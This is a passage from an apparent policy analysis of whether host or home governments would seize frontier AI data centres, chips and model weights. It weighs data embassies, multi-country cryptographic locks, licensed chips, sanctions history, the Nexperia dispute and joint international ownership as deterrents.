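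The World Economic Forum distinguishes agreements like Estonia's from laws that a host passes on its own. Bahrain, for example, lets foreign law govern data in designated cloud facilities. A government can pass such a law faster than it can negotiate a treaty, but it can also repeal the law without anyone else's consent. A rule about which law governs the data also does not determine who keeps the machines.

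Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law goes further. The Saudi communications regulator, CST (2025), consulted the public on it between 14 April and 14 May 2025. It would create three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would serve only a foreign government and operate under that government's law.
- In an extended hub, an operator and its customers could run their work under the law of a guest country.
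- In a virtual hub, a service provider would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state.

Private hubs would get the strongest protection. The draft offers "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. "Technology stack" could be read to include the chips. But Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* reports that the cabinet could end any of these arrangements "to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty". The privileges would then continue for an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on the kind of hub. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* lists diplomatic problems as another ground for ending an arrangement.

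That 120-day notice period would protect the three frontier assets unequally. A developer could erase its weights from a Saudi data centre within hours. It could probably remove the chips in time if Saudi customs let them leave, but it would have to abandon the building and its power supply. The host could therefore end the arrangement lawfully and keep the asset that is hardest to move. The law was still a draft in May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

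Even the strongest form of data embassy depends on the host's restraint. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, although the Vienna Convention plainly forbids such entry. Mexico broke off relations, but Ecuador kept him in custody. A data embassy increases the diplomatic harm to the host from a seizure, which counts towards P in the seizure test. It lowers q only if the guest uses its legal rights to install encryption or to move its weights out in time.

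### The Gulf data-centre agreements

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier data centres there. G42's campus in Abu Dhabi would eventually use five gigawatts of power, of which one gigawatt would go to a site for OpenAI. Computer Weekly reported that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had ordered 18,000 Nvidia chips, the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand over five years.

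The published terms contain little about seizure by the host. The American government's main concern was that the chips might reach China. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and the Saudi state company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Neither government has published a promise not to take over a site, or a procedure to follow if it did.

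Expropriation of the chips themselves is hardly an issue in Saudi Arabia, because a state-owned company is buying them. But foreign developers that rent these chips risk losing their weights and the computing time they have paid for. The position in Abu Dhabi is similar, because G42 has close ties to its government. The main deterrent to seizure in both places is that future chip deliveries need an American licence. This leverage weakens as the number of installed chips grows.

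### Data centres that need several countries' permission

A technical lock can protect an asset that has to stay in the host state. Bostrom's version would give foreign countries a way to resist if the American government nationalised an AI company. Each of M countries would receive a secret cryptographic key and use it at regular intervals to sign a message to the data centres. The machines there could verify signatures but not produce them, and they would keep running only as long as at least N valid messages arrived in each period.

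The machines stop when fewer than N of the M countries send their messages, so at least M − N + 1 countries must withhold theirs to stop the machines. With M = 9 and N = 4, that is six countries. This matches Bostrom's illustration, in which no single country could halt the data centres but any two-thirds of the countries could.

The scheme can fail in two ways. If the host state obtains four valid signatures through threats, bribery or theft, it can run the machines whatever the other five countries do. If it holds one of the nine keys itself, it needs only three more signatures. The machines can also stop by accident if six countries lose their keys, since only three keys would remain.

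Raising N makes the lock harder to overcome but easier to trigger by accident. The table below assumes that each of the nine countries has a 70% chance of withholding its message after a seizure and a 5% chance of failing to send it in an ordinary week.

| Messages needed (N) | Countries that must withhold to stop the machines | Keys the host can obtain without defeating the lock | Keys that can be lost without stopping the machines | Chance that enough countries withhold after a seizure | Average time between accidental stops |
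|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 73% | About 17,000 years |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 90% | About 580 years |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 99.6% | About 2 years |

These figures seem to favour N = 5 over N = 4, but they treat the nine decisions as independent, which they wouldn't be. If the host were the United States, several of its allies would probably give in to the same pressure at about the same time. Some holders would also hesitate because their own hospitals and companies used the data centres they were about to stop. Nine close allies of the host could therefore be little better than two or three independent holders, so the choice of countries matters at least as much as the choice of N.

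Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to. If each leader could use one alone, a single government could stop the whole project, and a hostile state would have to coerce only one leader. Bostrom's threshold avoids both problems.

### Splitting the weights among holders

The same principle can protect model weights. The owner encrypts them and divides the key among several holders, so that only a large enough group of holders can reconstruct the key and read the weights.

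The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key among several holders in 1979. To let any two holders recover the key, the owner draws a straight line on a graph so that it crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each holder a different point on the line. Two points fix the line and therefore the key. A single point is no help, since lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require six holders instead of two, the owner replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

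Forethought proposes using a split of this kind, if technically feasible, to prevent the United States from taking over the proposed joint project after AGI is created. Each founding country would hold a part, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decryption. Forethought suggests nine founders, so six would have to agree and any four could block it. The United States would have 52% of the votes on ordinary decisions but only one of nine votes on decryption.

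Splitting protects stored weights much better than weights in use. Chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, and a popular model runs all day. If the host seized the site, the holders could protect the backups and any unreleased models by refusing to cooperate, but the decrypted working copy would already be in the building. Some chips have protected areas that hide their contents even from the machine's owner, which could remove much of this weakness.

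### Chips that need a periodic licence

A third kind of lock is built into the chip. In one proposed design, each chip has an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. A licensing authority regularly sends a signed licence that tops up the allowance. If no licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the chip stops. In another design, the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying, which shows that the commercial version of the idea works.

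The length of the licence limits what a seizing state gets. If chips are useful for three years and each licence lasts 30 days, a state that seizes them can use them for at most about 3% of their working life. That would bring q for the chips close to zero, although 30 days might be enough for a government with one urgent task. A shorter licence leaves the state with less, but a brief failure at the licensing authority could then stop every data centre that depends on it.

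### What exists and what is only proposed

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware measures for governing AI on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Those that would help against seizure are mostly toward the speculative end.

| Measure | Effect after a seizure | Ansari's rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to distant servers | Reveals that someone has moved the chips | Near-term in software; better-protected versions need research |
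| Protected areas inside chips | Keep weights unreadable to whoever controls the building | Commercial versions exist; versions fit for international agreements need research |
| Chips that stop without a licence | Leave the state with chips that soon stop working | Needs research |
| Disabling chips from abroad | Lets an outside authority cut them off | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Approval of large training runs by several parties | Prevents one government from starting a run alone | Speculative, with no prototype |

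Bostrom's scheme belongs with the last two. Nobody has settled who would choose the countries, how they would look after their keys, or what should happen when one stops responding. Licensed chips are closer to being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the necessary security, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore lead to widespread deployment between late 2031 and 2034.

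Owners might be able to lock the chips they already have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and controls what the chip may do. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but they doubt that today's chips would be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

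That doubt is more serious for seizure than for the arms-control agreements these researchers have in mind. Ansari argues that a lock need not be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear inspections. This standard is sensible for a state that wants to cheat in secret, but a state that has sent soldiers into a data centre has already given up secrecy and won't mind leaving evidence. A lock against seizure has to keep working for as long as the chips and weights are valuable, in a building that the state controls.

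### The aircraft that Russia kept

Russian aviation provides the best real test of whether dependence on foreign suppliers makes seized equipment useless. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing more than 500 aircraft from foreign owners. Western sanctions forced the owners to end the leases within weeks. The owners recovered a few dozen planes, and Russia kept more than 400, worth roughly $10 billion. Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical help, and Bermuda, where owners had registered many of the planes, suspended their safety certificates. Russia let the airlines register the planes in Russia and keep flying them.

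Most of the fleet kept flying, although some experts had expected a shortage of parts to ground much of it within a year or so. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 112 million in 2024. These totals include flights on planes that Russia built or owned, but the airlines could not have carried that many people without the foreign planes. They took parts from some planes to keep others flying and bought more through intermediaries in other countries. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023.

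The newest planes were the hardest to keep flying. In late 2024 the Russian press reported that about half of the country's 66 most modern Airbus narrow-body jets were idle, mainly because of engine problems that Russian workshops could not fix. Russia also could not send the seized planes to many foreign airports, where their owners might have had them impounded. That risk was probably one reason why, from 2023, a Russian insurer used state money to buy out many of the owners, with permission from Western governments. AerCap, the largest leasing company, was paid $645 million for 17 planes and five spare engines.

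Most owners also claimed on their insurance, and the insurers fought them in court. AerCap sought about $3.5 billion under its general policy, or a smaller sum under its war-risk cover. In June 2025 the High Court in London decided that the owners had lost the planes on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export, and that the war-risk insurers had to pay. AerCap won about $1 billion, the limit of its war-risk cover, more than three years after losing the planes.

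### How chips differ from aircraft

Spare parts give a chip supplier even less leverage than they gave aircraft makers. An airliner needs regular overhauls and certified parts to fly safely, but a data centre can switch off a faulty chip and use the others. According to Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times over 54 days on a system of about 16,000 chips. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, about 8% of the chips would have been lost each year, and more than three-quarters would still have been working after three years.

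A state that needs replacement chips can smuggle them more easily than aircraft engines. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are small enough to smuggle, although some rival designs are much harder to steal. A data centre also never leaves the country, so its former owner cannot impound it abroad, as the owner of a seized aircraft might at a foreign airport.

Chips lose value more because they become outdated than because they break down. An airliner built in 2015 is still a good airliner in 2026, but AI chips may lose most of their value within three years. This limits what a state gains by seizing chips, but only if it is thinking several years ahead.

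Nobody could switch off the planes in Russia from abroad, so the airlines had years to find other suppliers. Engineers could build a lock into a chip, however, and chips that needed a monthly licence would give a seizing state only weeks. For the rich importing host in the invented example, a working licence scheme could bring q low enough to remove the gain from seizure, but refusing spare parts alone probably could not.

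### The risks of a shared off-switch

A lock that can stop a seized data centre can also stop one that nobody has seized. With M = 9 and N = 4, an attacker who blocked the messages of six countries would shut down every site that depended on them. Nine governments would have to protect their keys for decades, and the machines' software would have to be free of serious faults. The more hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the data centres, the more harm an accidental or malicious shutdown would do.

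The holders could also use the switch for purposes unrelated to seizure. Six countries in a trade dispute with the host could threaten to withhold their messages until it lowered its tariffs. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement because it would give a few chip-producing states power over their infrastructure. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained hidden means of control. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. A voluntary scheme would therefore need to persuade Nvidia, the dominant supplier, as well as the host.

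A treaty could limit the temptation by defining when holders may withhold their messages. It could let them stop the machines at once for seven days, and for longer only with an arbitral panel's approval. If holders had to wait for the panel to find that a seizure had taken place, and it took a month to decide, the host would have the assets for that month.

### Securing weights in more than one place

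Copies of weights in several countries are harder to protect than one copy. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that protecting weights against the most capable intelligence services would take isolated networks, guarded buildings and constant monitoring of staff. Forethought concedes that a project involving more countries may be harder to secure.

If each site holding a full copy of the weights had a 2% chance of losing them to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 2% with one site and about 17% with nine. Splitting the key lowers the risk, because a thief who needs six of nine parts gains nothing from the first five. Full copies abroad therefore make seizure by the home state less likely but theft more likely, while split keys reduce both risks. The advantage of splitting is smaller if the holders all use the same security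 software, since one flaw could then expose every part.

### Foreign vetoes and the home state

Security services in any host state will object to a foreign veto over machines their armed forces use. The Pentagon has penalised Anthropic over possible limits on the military use of Claude. A data centre that shut down unless Japan and Germany sent weekly messages would worry it far more. The Pentagon might refuse to buy from the company, or seize the site before the lock was working, as Russia may have moved against Yukos before an American partner could buy in.

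The host might accept a veto in exchange for something valuable, such as access to chips it could not otherwise buy. A country that imports its chips has reason to consider that bargain. The United States has much less reason to, because American companies design the chips and most of the world's AI computing power is already on its territory, with no foreign locks on it.

The American government could also replace locked assets. AI Frontiers quotes Sella Nevo, who led a study of how to secure model weights, as saying that most work in the laboratories does not need direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Few employees would therefore need to handle the weights, but many would still know how to build a similar model. If they stayed after a takeover and the government gave them unlocked chips from other American data centres, they could train a new one.

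In the invented example, the home state stops gaining from seizure when q falls to 0.55. If a takeover gave it the staff to build a replacement, locked weights would deter it only if the delay and expense of retraining reduced the $2,000 billion at stake by at least 45%, or $900 billion. A year's delay might do that during a close race with China, but if the United States were comfortably ahead, it could wait without losing as much.

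## Threatening penalties from outside

A government that could make good use of a seized data centre may still hold back if other countries would punish it. In the seizure test, the expected cost of that punishment is P = cD, where D is what the penalty would cost the host and c is the probability its government assigns to anyone imposing it. On the invented figures, the rich importing host stops gaining from seizure once P reaches $10.5 billion, so sanctions that would cost it $15 billion deter it only if it considers them at least 70% likely. For the developer's home state, P has to reach $400 billion.

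Threatening a larger penalty (raising D) is easier than making the threat more credible (raising c). A penalty is due only after the seizure has happened, and imposing it also hurts the punishing government. Carrying out the threat might win compensation for that government's citizens or discourage the next seizure, but the government would often lose less by doing nothing.

| Penalty | Who would carry it out | What it costs them | Which hosts would believe the threat |
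|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off aid | The owner's home state | Little money, but some influence over the host | Poor hosts that receive a lot of aid |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Large economies, preferably together | Lost sales, higher prices, retaliation | Hosts that depend on their markets or banks |
| Counter-seizure | Any state with the host's property on its territory | Less, since it gains the property, but it may frighten investors | Hosts with a lot of property abroad |
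| Denying supplies | States whose companies make something the host can't | Lost sales, and the host may build its own supply | Hosts with no other supplier |
| Force | Great powers | Lives, money and the risk of a wider war | Weak hosts without a strong protector |

The United Nations Security Council could make sanctions binding on every country, but the United States and China can each veto them.

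### Aid cut-offs and the Hickenlooper Amendment

In 1962 the governor of a Brazilian state took over a telephone company owned by the American firm ITT. McInnis (1973), in *The American Congress and Foreign Policy-Making*, traces the Hickenlooper Amendment to this case. Congress passed the amendment later that year, requiring the president to suspend aid to any country that took American property and did not take appropriate steps towards compensation within six months. Its sponsor, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, was trying to bring c close to 1 by leaving the president no choice. According to *Requiem for Hickenlooper*, he later recalled insisting that the rule be "absolute and not subject to any waiver".

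Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, was the first country to lose its aid. It had taken over installations belonging to Western oil companies, and the United States stopped economic aid from 1 February 1963, when the six months ran out. *Ceylon And U.S. Aid* (The Press, 1963) treats the cut-off as a fair warning carried out. Within about a year, Ceylon took over the rest of the companies' local business. It agreed to pay compensation in 1965, after an election brought in a new government. The loss of aid may have helped the owners get paid, but it did not prevent either takeover.

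Even a mandatory penalty leaves officials some discretion, as the American response to Peru showed. Peru's new military government seized an American oil company's property in October 1968. The Nixon administration did not want to quarrel with all of Latin America over one company, so it treated the company's appeal to the Peruvian authorities as a step towards compensation and never formally applied the amendment. In 1973 Congress gave the president the power to waive it.

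*Requiem for Hickenlooper* cites a 1968 study of the amendment's failure to prevent nationalisations. The amendment probably did fail, although nobody can count the seizures that governments considered and then dropped for fear of losing aid. The threat of an aid cut-off has also weakened since the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. It cannot deter rich importing hosts, which receive no aid, but it could still deter a poorer host from seizing a small site. In the version where only the cloud company leaves, the borrowing host gains $30 million by seizing. An aid programme worth $40 million to that host would be enough to deter it if it thought the cut-off more than 75% likely.

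### What American pressure won for investors

In *The Empire Trap*, the economic historian Noel Maurer studied how the US government intervened for American investors abroad from the 1890s onwards. He finds that in almost every case of expropriation, American sanctions or covert action obtained compensation of at least the property's market value. The main exception is Cuba, which has not paid for the American property it took after its revolution.

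This record of payment is much better than the arbitration cases suggest, but foreign governments still kept taking American property. Perhaps they did not expect to pay, or wanted the property for reasons that had little to do with money. The second possibility matters more for AI, because governments may want the assets mainly for their strategic value.

The trap in Maurer's title is that investors with influence in Washington drew presidents into disputes they often had strategic reasons to avoid, especially during the Cold War. International arbitration later gave presidents an acceptable excuse to stay out. An arrangement that sends AI owners to arbitration may therefore raise E but lower P, because their home government can tell them to wait for the award.

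Research on sanctions in general is less encouraging. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who compiled the best-known list of cases, judged that sanctions had contributed to success about a third of the time. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 of their successes and accepted only five, arguing that force or other causes explained most of the rest. Both counts leave out cases where the threat alone worked, which matter most for deterrence.

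### Force, and the raid on Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom US prosecutors had charged with drug offences. The previous month, when announcing a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers, President Trump had demanded the return of oil, land and other assets that he said Venezuela had stolen. On the day of the raid he again described Venezuela's seizures of oil assets as a theft of American property. The formal justification was the criminal case, and the administration had other grievances against Maduro, so it is hard to tell how much the seizures influenced the decision to attack.

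The seizure that still caused the most resentment dated from 2007, when Hugo Chávez's government made foreign oil companies give up majority control of their projects. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and lost their assets. A raid almost 19 years later came too late to deter Chávez, who had died in 2013, and it did not get the companies paid quickly. On 9 January Trump signed an order that protected Venezuelan oil revenue held by the US Treasury from creditors, including ConocoPhillips, which had an arbitration award of more than $8 billion. The same day, he told oil executives that he would not look at their past losses.

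After Caracas, a weak government thinking of seizing an American-owned data centre has to consider that the United States might respond with force. But that threat protects owners only if they come from a powerful country whose president takes an interest. The president may also use the owners' complaint for his own purposes, as the order on oil revenue suggests.

Force can also fail against a weak host when other countries support the host or the attacker's allies oppose the attack. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956, and Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn. The United States opposed the invasion and withheld financial support while the pound was falling, and Britain soon withdrew. Egypt kept the canal and agreed in 1958 to compensate the shareholders.

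### Nexperia

The best recent test of supply denial involves Nexperia, a chip maker based in the Netherlands and owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. It makes simple chips that switch power on and off in cars and household appliances. It produces 110 billion a year and meets about 40% of the European car industry's needs, according to Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
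| 29 September 2025 | The United States extends its export restrictions on listed companies, including Wingtech, to firms that they control, including Nexperia |
| 30 September | The Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, takes control powers over Nexperia |
| Early October | A court in Amsterdam suspends Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and places all but one of the shares with a trustee |
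| 4 October | China bans exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi Jinping agree a trade truce, and the United States suspends the new rule for a year |
| 9 November | China lifts its ban, having begun to ease it at the start of the month |
| 19 November | Karremans suspends his order |
| 11 November 2026 | The Amsterdam court orders Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia |

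Karremans acted under the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had used since 1952. It let him block or reverse company decisions but did not transfer ownership. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) accuses the chief executive of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The court acted separately, at the request of members of Nexperia's board. In February 2026 it ordered a full investigation, citing signs that a conflict of interest had been handled carelessly and that Zhang had responded to coming sanctions by changing strategy without internal consultation (The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*).

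China's ban hurt quickly because Nexperia's European factories make only semi-finished chips. More than 70% of its products pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging (Tan 2026: *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*). Dutch News (2025) puts the Chinese plant's output at around 50 billion chips a year. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close. In November, Honda built 53,646 vehicles in North America, down from 137,161 a year earlier. Honda estimated that chip shortages would reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen and its North American sales by 110,000 vehicles in the year to March 2026, according to the trade publication SemiMedia. Much of the damage fell on companies that had nothing to do with the Dutch order.

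People disagree about why the Dutch suspended the order. Karremans said that Nexperia had stopped the behaviour that prompted it and that China's easing of the ban was a sign of goodwill (Dutch News' *Dutch pause intervention at Nexperia after “constructive talks”* (2025)). Bruegel attributes the suspension to enormous Chinese pressure. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said that the Dutch had proposed the suspension themselves, and that it was a first step that fell short of full withdrawal.

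Jacobin's *The Dutch Confronted China. It Didn’t Go Well* (2025) argues that the Dutch acted under American pressure and retreated as soon as the Trump administration changed its position. Karremans denied acting under American pressure, but Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might escape the American restrictions if it removed its chief executive.

The timing best supports an explanation that combines the two. China had already lifted its ban when the Dutch suspended the order, so this was not a simple exchange. Both sides moved only after the truce, which removed the American rule that had made the matter urgent. The Dutch still had good reason to fear another ban, and suspending the order was a way to make one less likely without giving up much.

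The case is a limited test of deterrence, because China is not known to have threatened an export ban before the Dutch acted. Karremans told the Guardian shortly before suspending the order that he "would do it all again", though he later admitted to parliament that he could have handled things differently (Dutch News' *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025)). A year later, the ban had still not returned control of the company to its owner, Wingtech, because the minister could suspend his own order but the court's measures stayed in force. In November 2026 the court backed most of its new orders with fines of up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's account in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

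Both sides spent that year reducing their dependence on each other. The Dutch headquarters had interrupted shipments of wafers, the silicon discs that carry unfinished chips, to the Chinese plant. By September 2026 the Chinese business had found other sources and rebuilt its supply chain (Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). Meanwhile, headquarters was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. For simple chips, then, a supply cut loses much of its effect within about a year.

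### Counter-seizure

Nexperia also shows what happens when each side holds part of the same company. The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. In a lawsuit there, Wingtech demanded all the shares in the Dutch company free of charge unless the Amsterdam investigation ended. Wingtech says the officials have proposed leaving it the Chinese companies while outside investors take control of the rest. The officials deny trying to split the company.

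Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could, as a last resort, seize American data centres on their own soil if Washington breaks its promises. This would probably end in a similar division. The threat is more credible than most because the country that carries it out gains something. But all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18% of the world's AI computing power, a quarter of the American share, and American companies do not own all of it. A foreign government that seizes the data centres before Washington has taken over the developer punishes the shareholders it meant to protect, but if it waits, Washington can erase the weights and cut off the software first.

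### What others could withhold from the United States

The developer's home state looks self-sufficient in AI but depends on foreign factories for its chips. Companies do not publish full figures for their inventories, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on how the industry works.

| Supply | Who could withhold it | When American AI would feel the loss | What the supplier risks |
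|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips | The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker | A year or more for new machines, months for parts and repairs | ASML needs light sources made in California |
| Leading AI chips | Taiwan, home of TSMC | Weeks for new chips, but years for chips already installed | About three-quarters of TSMC's sales, and American protection |
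| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung | Weeks to a few months | Sales to its main AI customers, and American protection |
| Rare earths and other processed minerals | China | Months, depending on stockpiles | Lost sales and new tariffs |

According to the research firm TrendForce, makers of ordinary memory chips held only two to four weeks of stock in October 2025, down from 13 to 17 weeks a year earlier. An AI chip is useless without its memory, so South Korea could halt the supply of new American AI chips about as effectively as Taiwan could.

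Installed chips, however, would keep working. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If US capacity would otherwise have grown at that rate, a year without new chips would leave the United States with 30% of the computing power it had expected. It would still have its existing capacity, which is 72% of today's world total. If all other countries kept growing at the old rate, their combined capacity would overtake that of the United States after about nine and a half months. This is a serious penalty for a government planning several years ahead, but it hardly affects one that expects to get what it wants within six months. The United States also has some chip production of its own, including TSMC's plants in Arizona, which the same government could seize.

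China has shown that withholding supplies can change US policy. In 2025 it halted exports of critical minerals and magnets, and the United States responded by cutting tariffs and agreeing to let China buy advanced chips, according to the think tank CEPA. In return, China only paused its controls for a year. But it would be harder to make a president return a nationalised AI company, which he would consider vital, than lower a tariff, which takes only a signature. China would also use its leverage for its own ends, which are unlikely to include defending American shareholders.

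Threats to cut off supplies become weaker with use. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States long kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal. That possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines even once, the US government would spend almost any amount to have them built in America.

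### Why allies may not punish the state that defends them

Apart from China, the countries in the table depend on the United States for their defence. Taiwan needs American weapons and hopes for American help against a Chinese invasion. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. If any of them threatened to stop chip supplies over the rights of foreign shareholders, it would risk its own security to protect someone else's investment. American officials know this, so they would set c close to zero.

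The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 was a small test of how allies would respond. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe a scramble for other suppliers. No ally is known to have withheld anything from the United States in return. But the order lasted less than three weeks and took nobody's property, so a full nationalisation might provoke a stronger response.

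Allies sometimes threaten their protector when they have enough at stake. In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on several European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. European governments discussed retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and Trump withdrew his threat within days. Falling share prices and talks with NATO's secretary general may have mattered as much. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that economic threats tend to work better between allies than between enemies, because an ally that gives way worries less about how the other will use the advantage it gains. On that view, an allied threat against an American seizure could succeed if any ally were willing to make one.

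Tan proposes that allies commit in advance to answer Chinese coercion together. If China had stopped Nexperia's exports, for example, they would all have restricted their own sales to China of machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts. He concedes that this works only if no member defects. The same pledge aimed at the United States would be harder to keep, because the members with the most important supplies would also be the most exposed to American retaliation. They might still agree to a modest, automatic penalty, such as a 60-day pause in deliveries of new lithography machines, with all members sharing ASML's losses. Washington would be more likely to believe this threat than one of a total embargo, but the penalty would be far smaller than $400 billion.

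### Penalties that arrive too late

Suppose that sanctions would cost the developer's home state $150 billion a year. They would have to last about two years and eight months to reach the $400 billion needed to deter its government from seizing the systems. If the government expected the systems to give it a decisive lead within 18 months, after which it could ignore the sanctions or force others to lift them, it would expect to lose only $225 billion and would seize them. Doubling the sanctions to $300 billion a year would raise the expected loss to $450 billion and deter it. If it expected the lead within a year, however, the expected loss would be at most $300 billion, which would not be enough.

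Other countries might also abandon sanctions as their target neared dominance, since a state that expects to need the winner's goodwill or technology has little reason to be the last one enforcing them. A penalty against a bid for dominance therefore has to take effect within weeks, while the outcome is still uncertain. China imposed its export ban on Nexperia four days after the Dutch order, but few penalties that could seriously hurt the United States can be imposed that quickly.

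### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A state that saw a rival nearing a decisive advantage would disrupt the project before it succeeded, first covertly and, if that failed, by attacking the data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states spell out what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals verify what they are doing.

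Critics doubt the nuclear comparison. A missile launch is unmistakable, but outsiders can't easily tell how close a laboratory is to a decisive system, so they might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Researchers at the RAND Corporation questioned whether sabotage could reliably stop a programme and warned that it could start a war. Even if an attack destroys a building, the developer can restart from copies of the weights elsewhere. The threat also gives every state a reason to hide its best work and to strike early. Supporters can reply that a rival facing permanent subordination might attack even without a written doctrine, so clear warnings are better than none.

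The proposal has a further weakness as a deterrent to seizure, because a penalty counts towards P only if the government can avoid it by leaving the company alone. A rival that fears an American superintelligence will fear it whether the Pentagon or private shareholders own the project, so it would threaten sabotage either way. The threat would deter nationalisation only if rivals treated a government takeover as one of the acts that provoke an attack. Otherwise it could encourage nationalisation, because a government that expects attacks on its country's data centres has a good argument for putting them under military control.

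## Building a joint international project

States could also own and run frontier AI together. The data centres would still be on some country's territory, and that country's police could expel the other partners. Governments have jointly owned uranium enrichment plants and satellites, and in 1946 the United States proposed joint ownership for nearly all of atomic energy.

### Atomic plants balanced among nations

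In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and knew that others would follow. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on how to control the technology. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, led its consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. National governments could keep research reactors and other work that the consultants considered safe.

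The consultants did not think inspectors could police plants that governments ran. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its owner's intentions. If the Authority alone could run such plants, one run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

A host could still seize the Authority's own plants, and the consultants admitted that the Authority could not defend them. An international guard, they wrote, "could be little more than a token". They relied instead on a charter that would spread the plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would know that its rivals had similar plants on theirs.

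In the seizure test, this lowers V, the value of the asset to the state, because the seized plant no longer puts its new owner ahead, though it works as well as before. If $1,500 billion of the invented home state's $2,000 billion V comes from being ahead of other countries, and the other figures are unchanged, the state no longer gains from seizure once V falls below about $1,570 billion. Its rivals could lower V that far by cancelling only about 29% of the value of its lead, provided they could run their own plants without its help.

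Balance lets every host country use the asset alone, which splitting the key to a set of model weights would prevent. If the arrangement collapsed, each host would be left with a plant that could make bomb material. The consultants saw this as protection in case the United Nations failed, but it is less reassuring for a technology that might be dangerous in anyone's hands.

The plan never took effect, so nobody found out whether balance would deter a seizure. President Truman gave it to the financier Bernard Baruch, who added punishments that no country could veto and presented the revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted atomic weapons banned and the American ones destroyed before any controls began, while the United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls worked. Soviet officials also objected to part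 of their industry being owned by an authority in which they would be outvoted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The disagreement about timing would be hard to avoid with AI too. A balance of plants between countries protects the partners only once the plants abroad are running. Until then, the partners depend on the goodwill of the country that already has most of the plants, which for AI is the United States.

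### Britain and the McMahon Act

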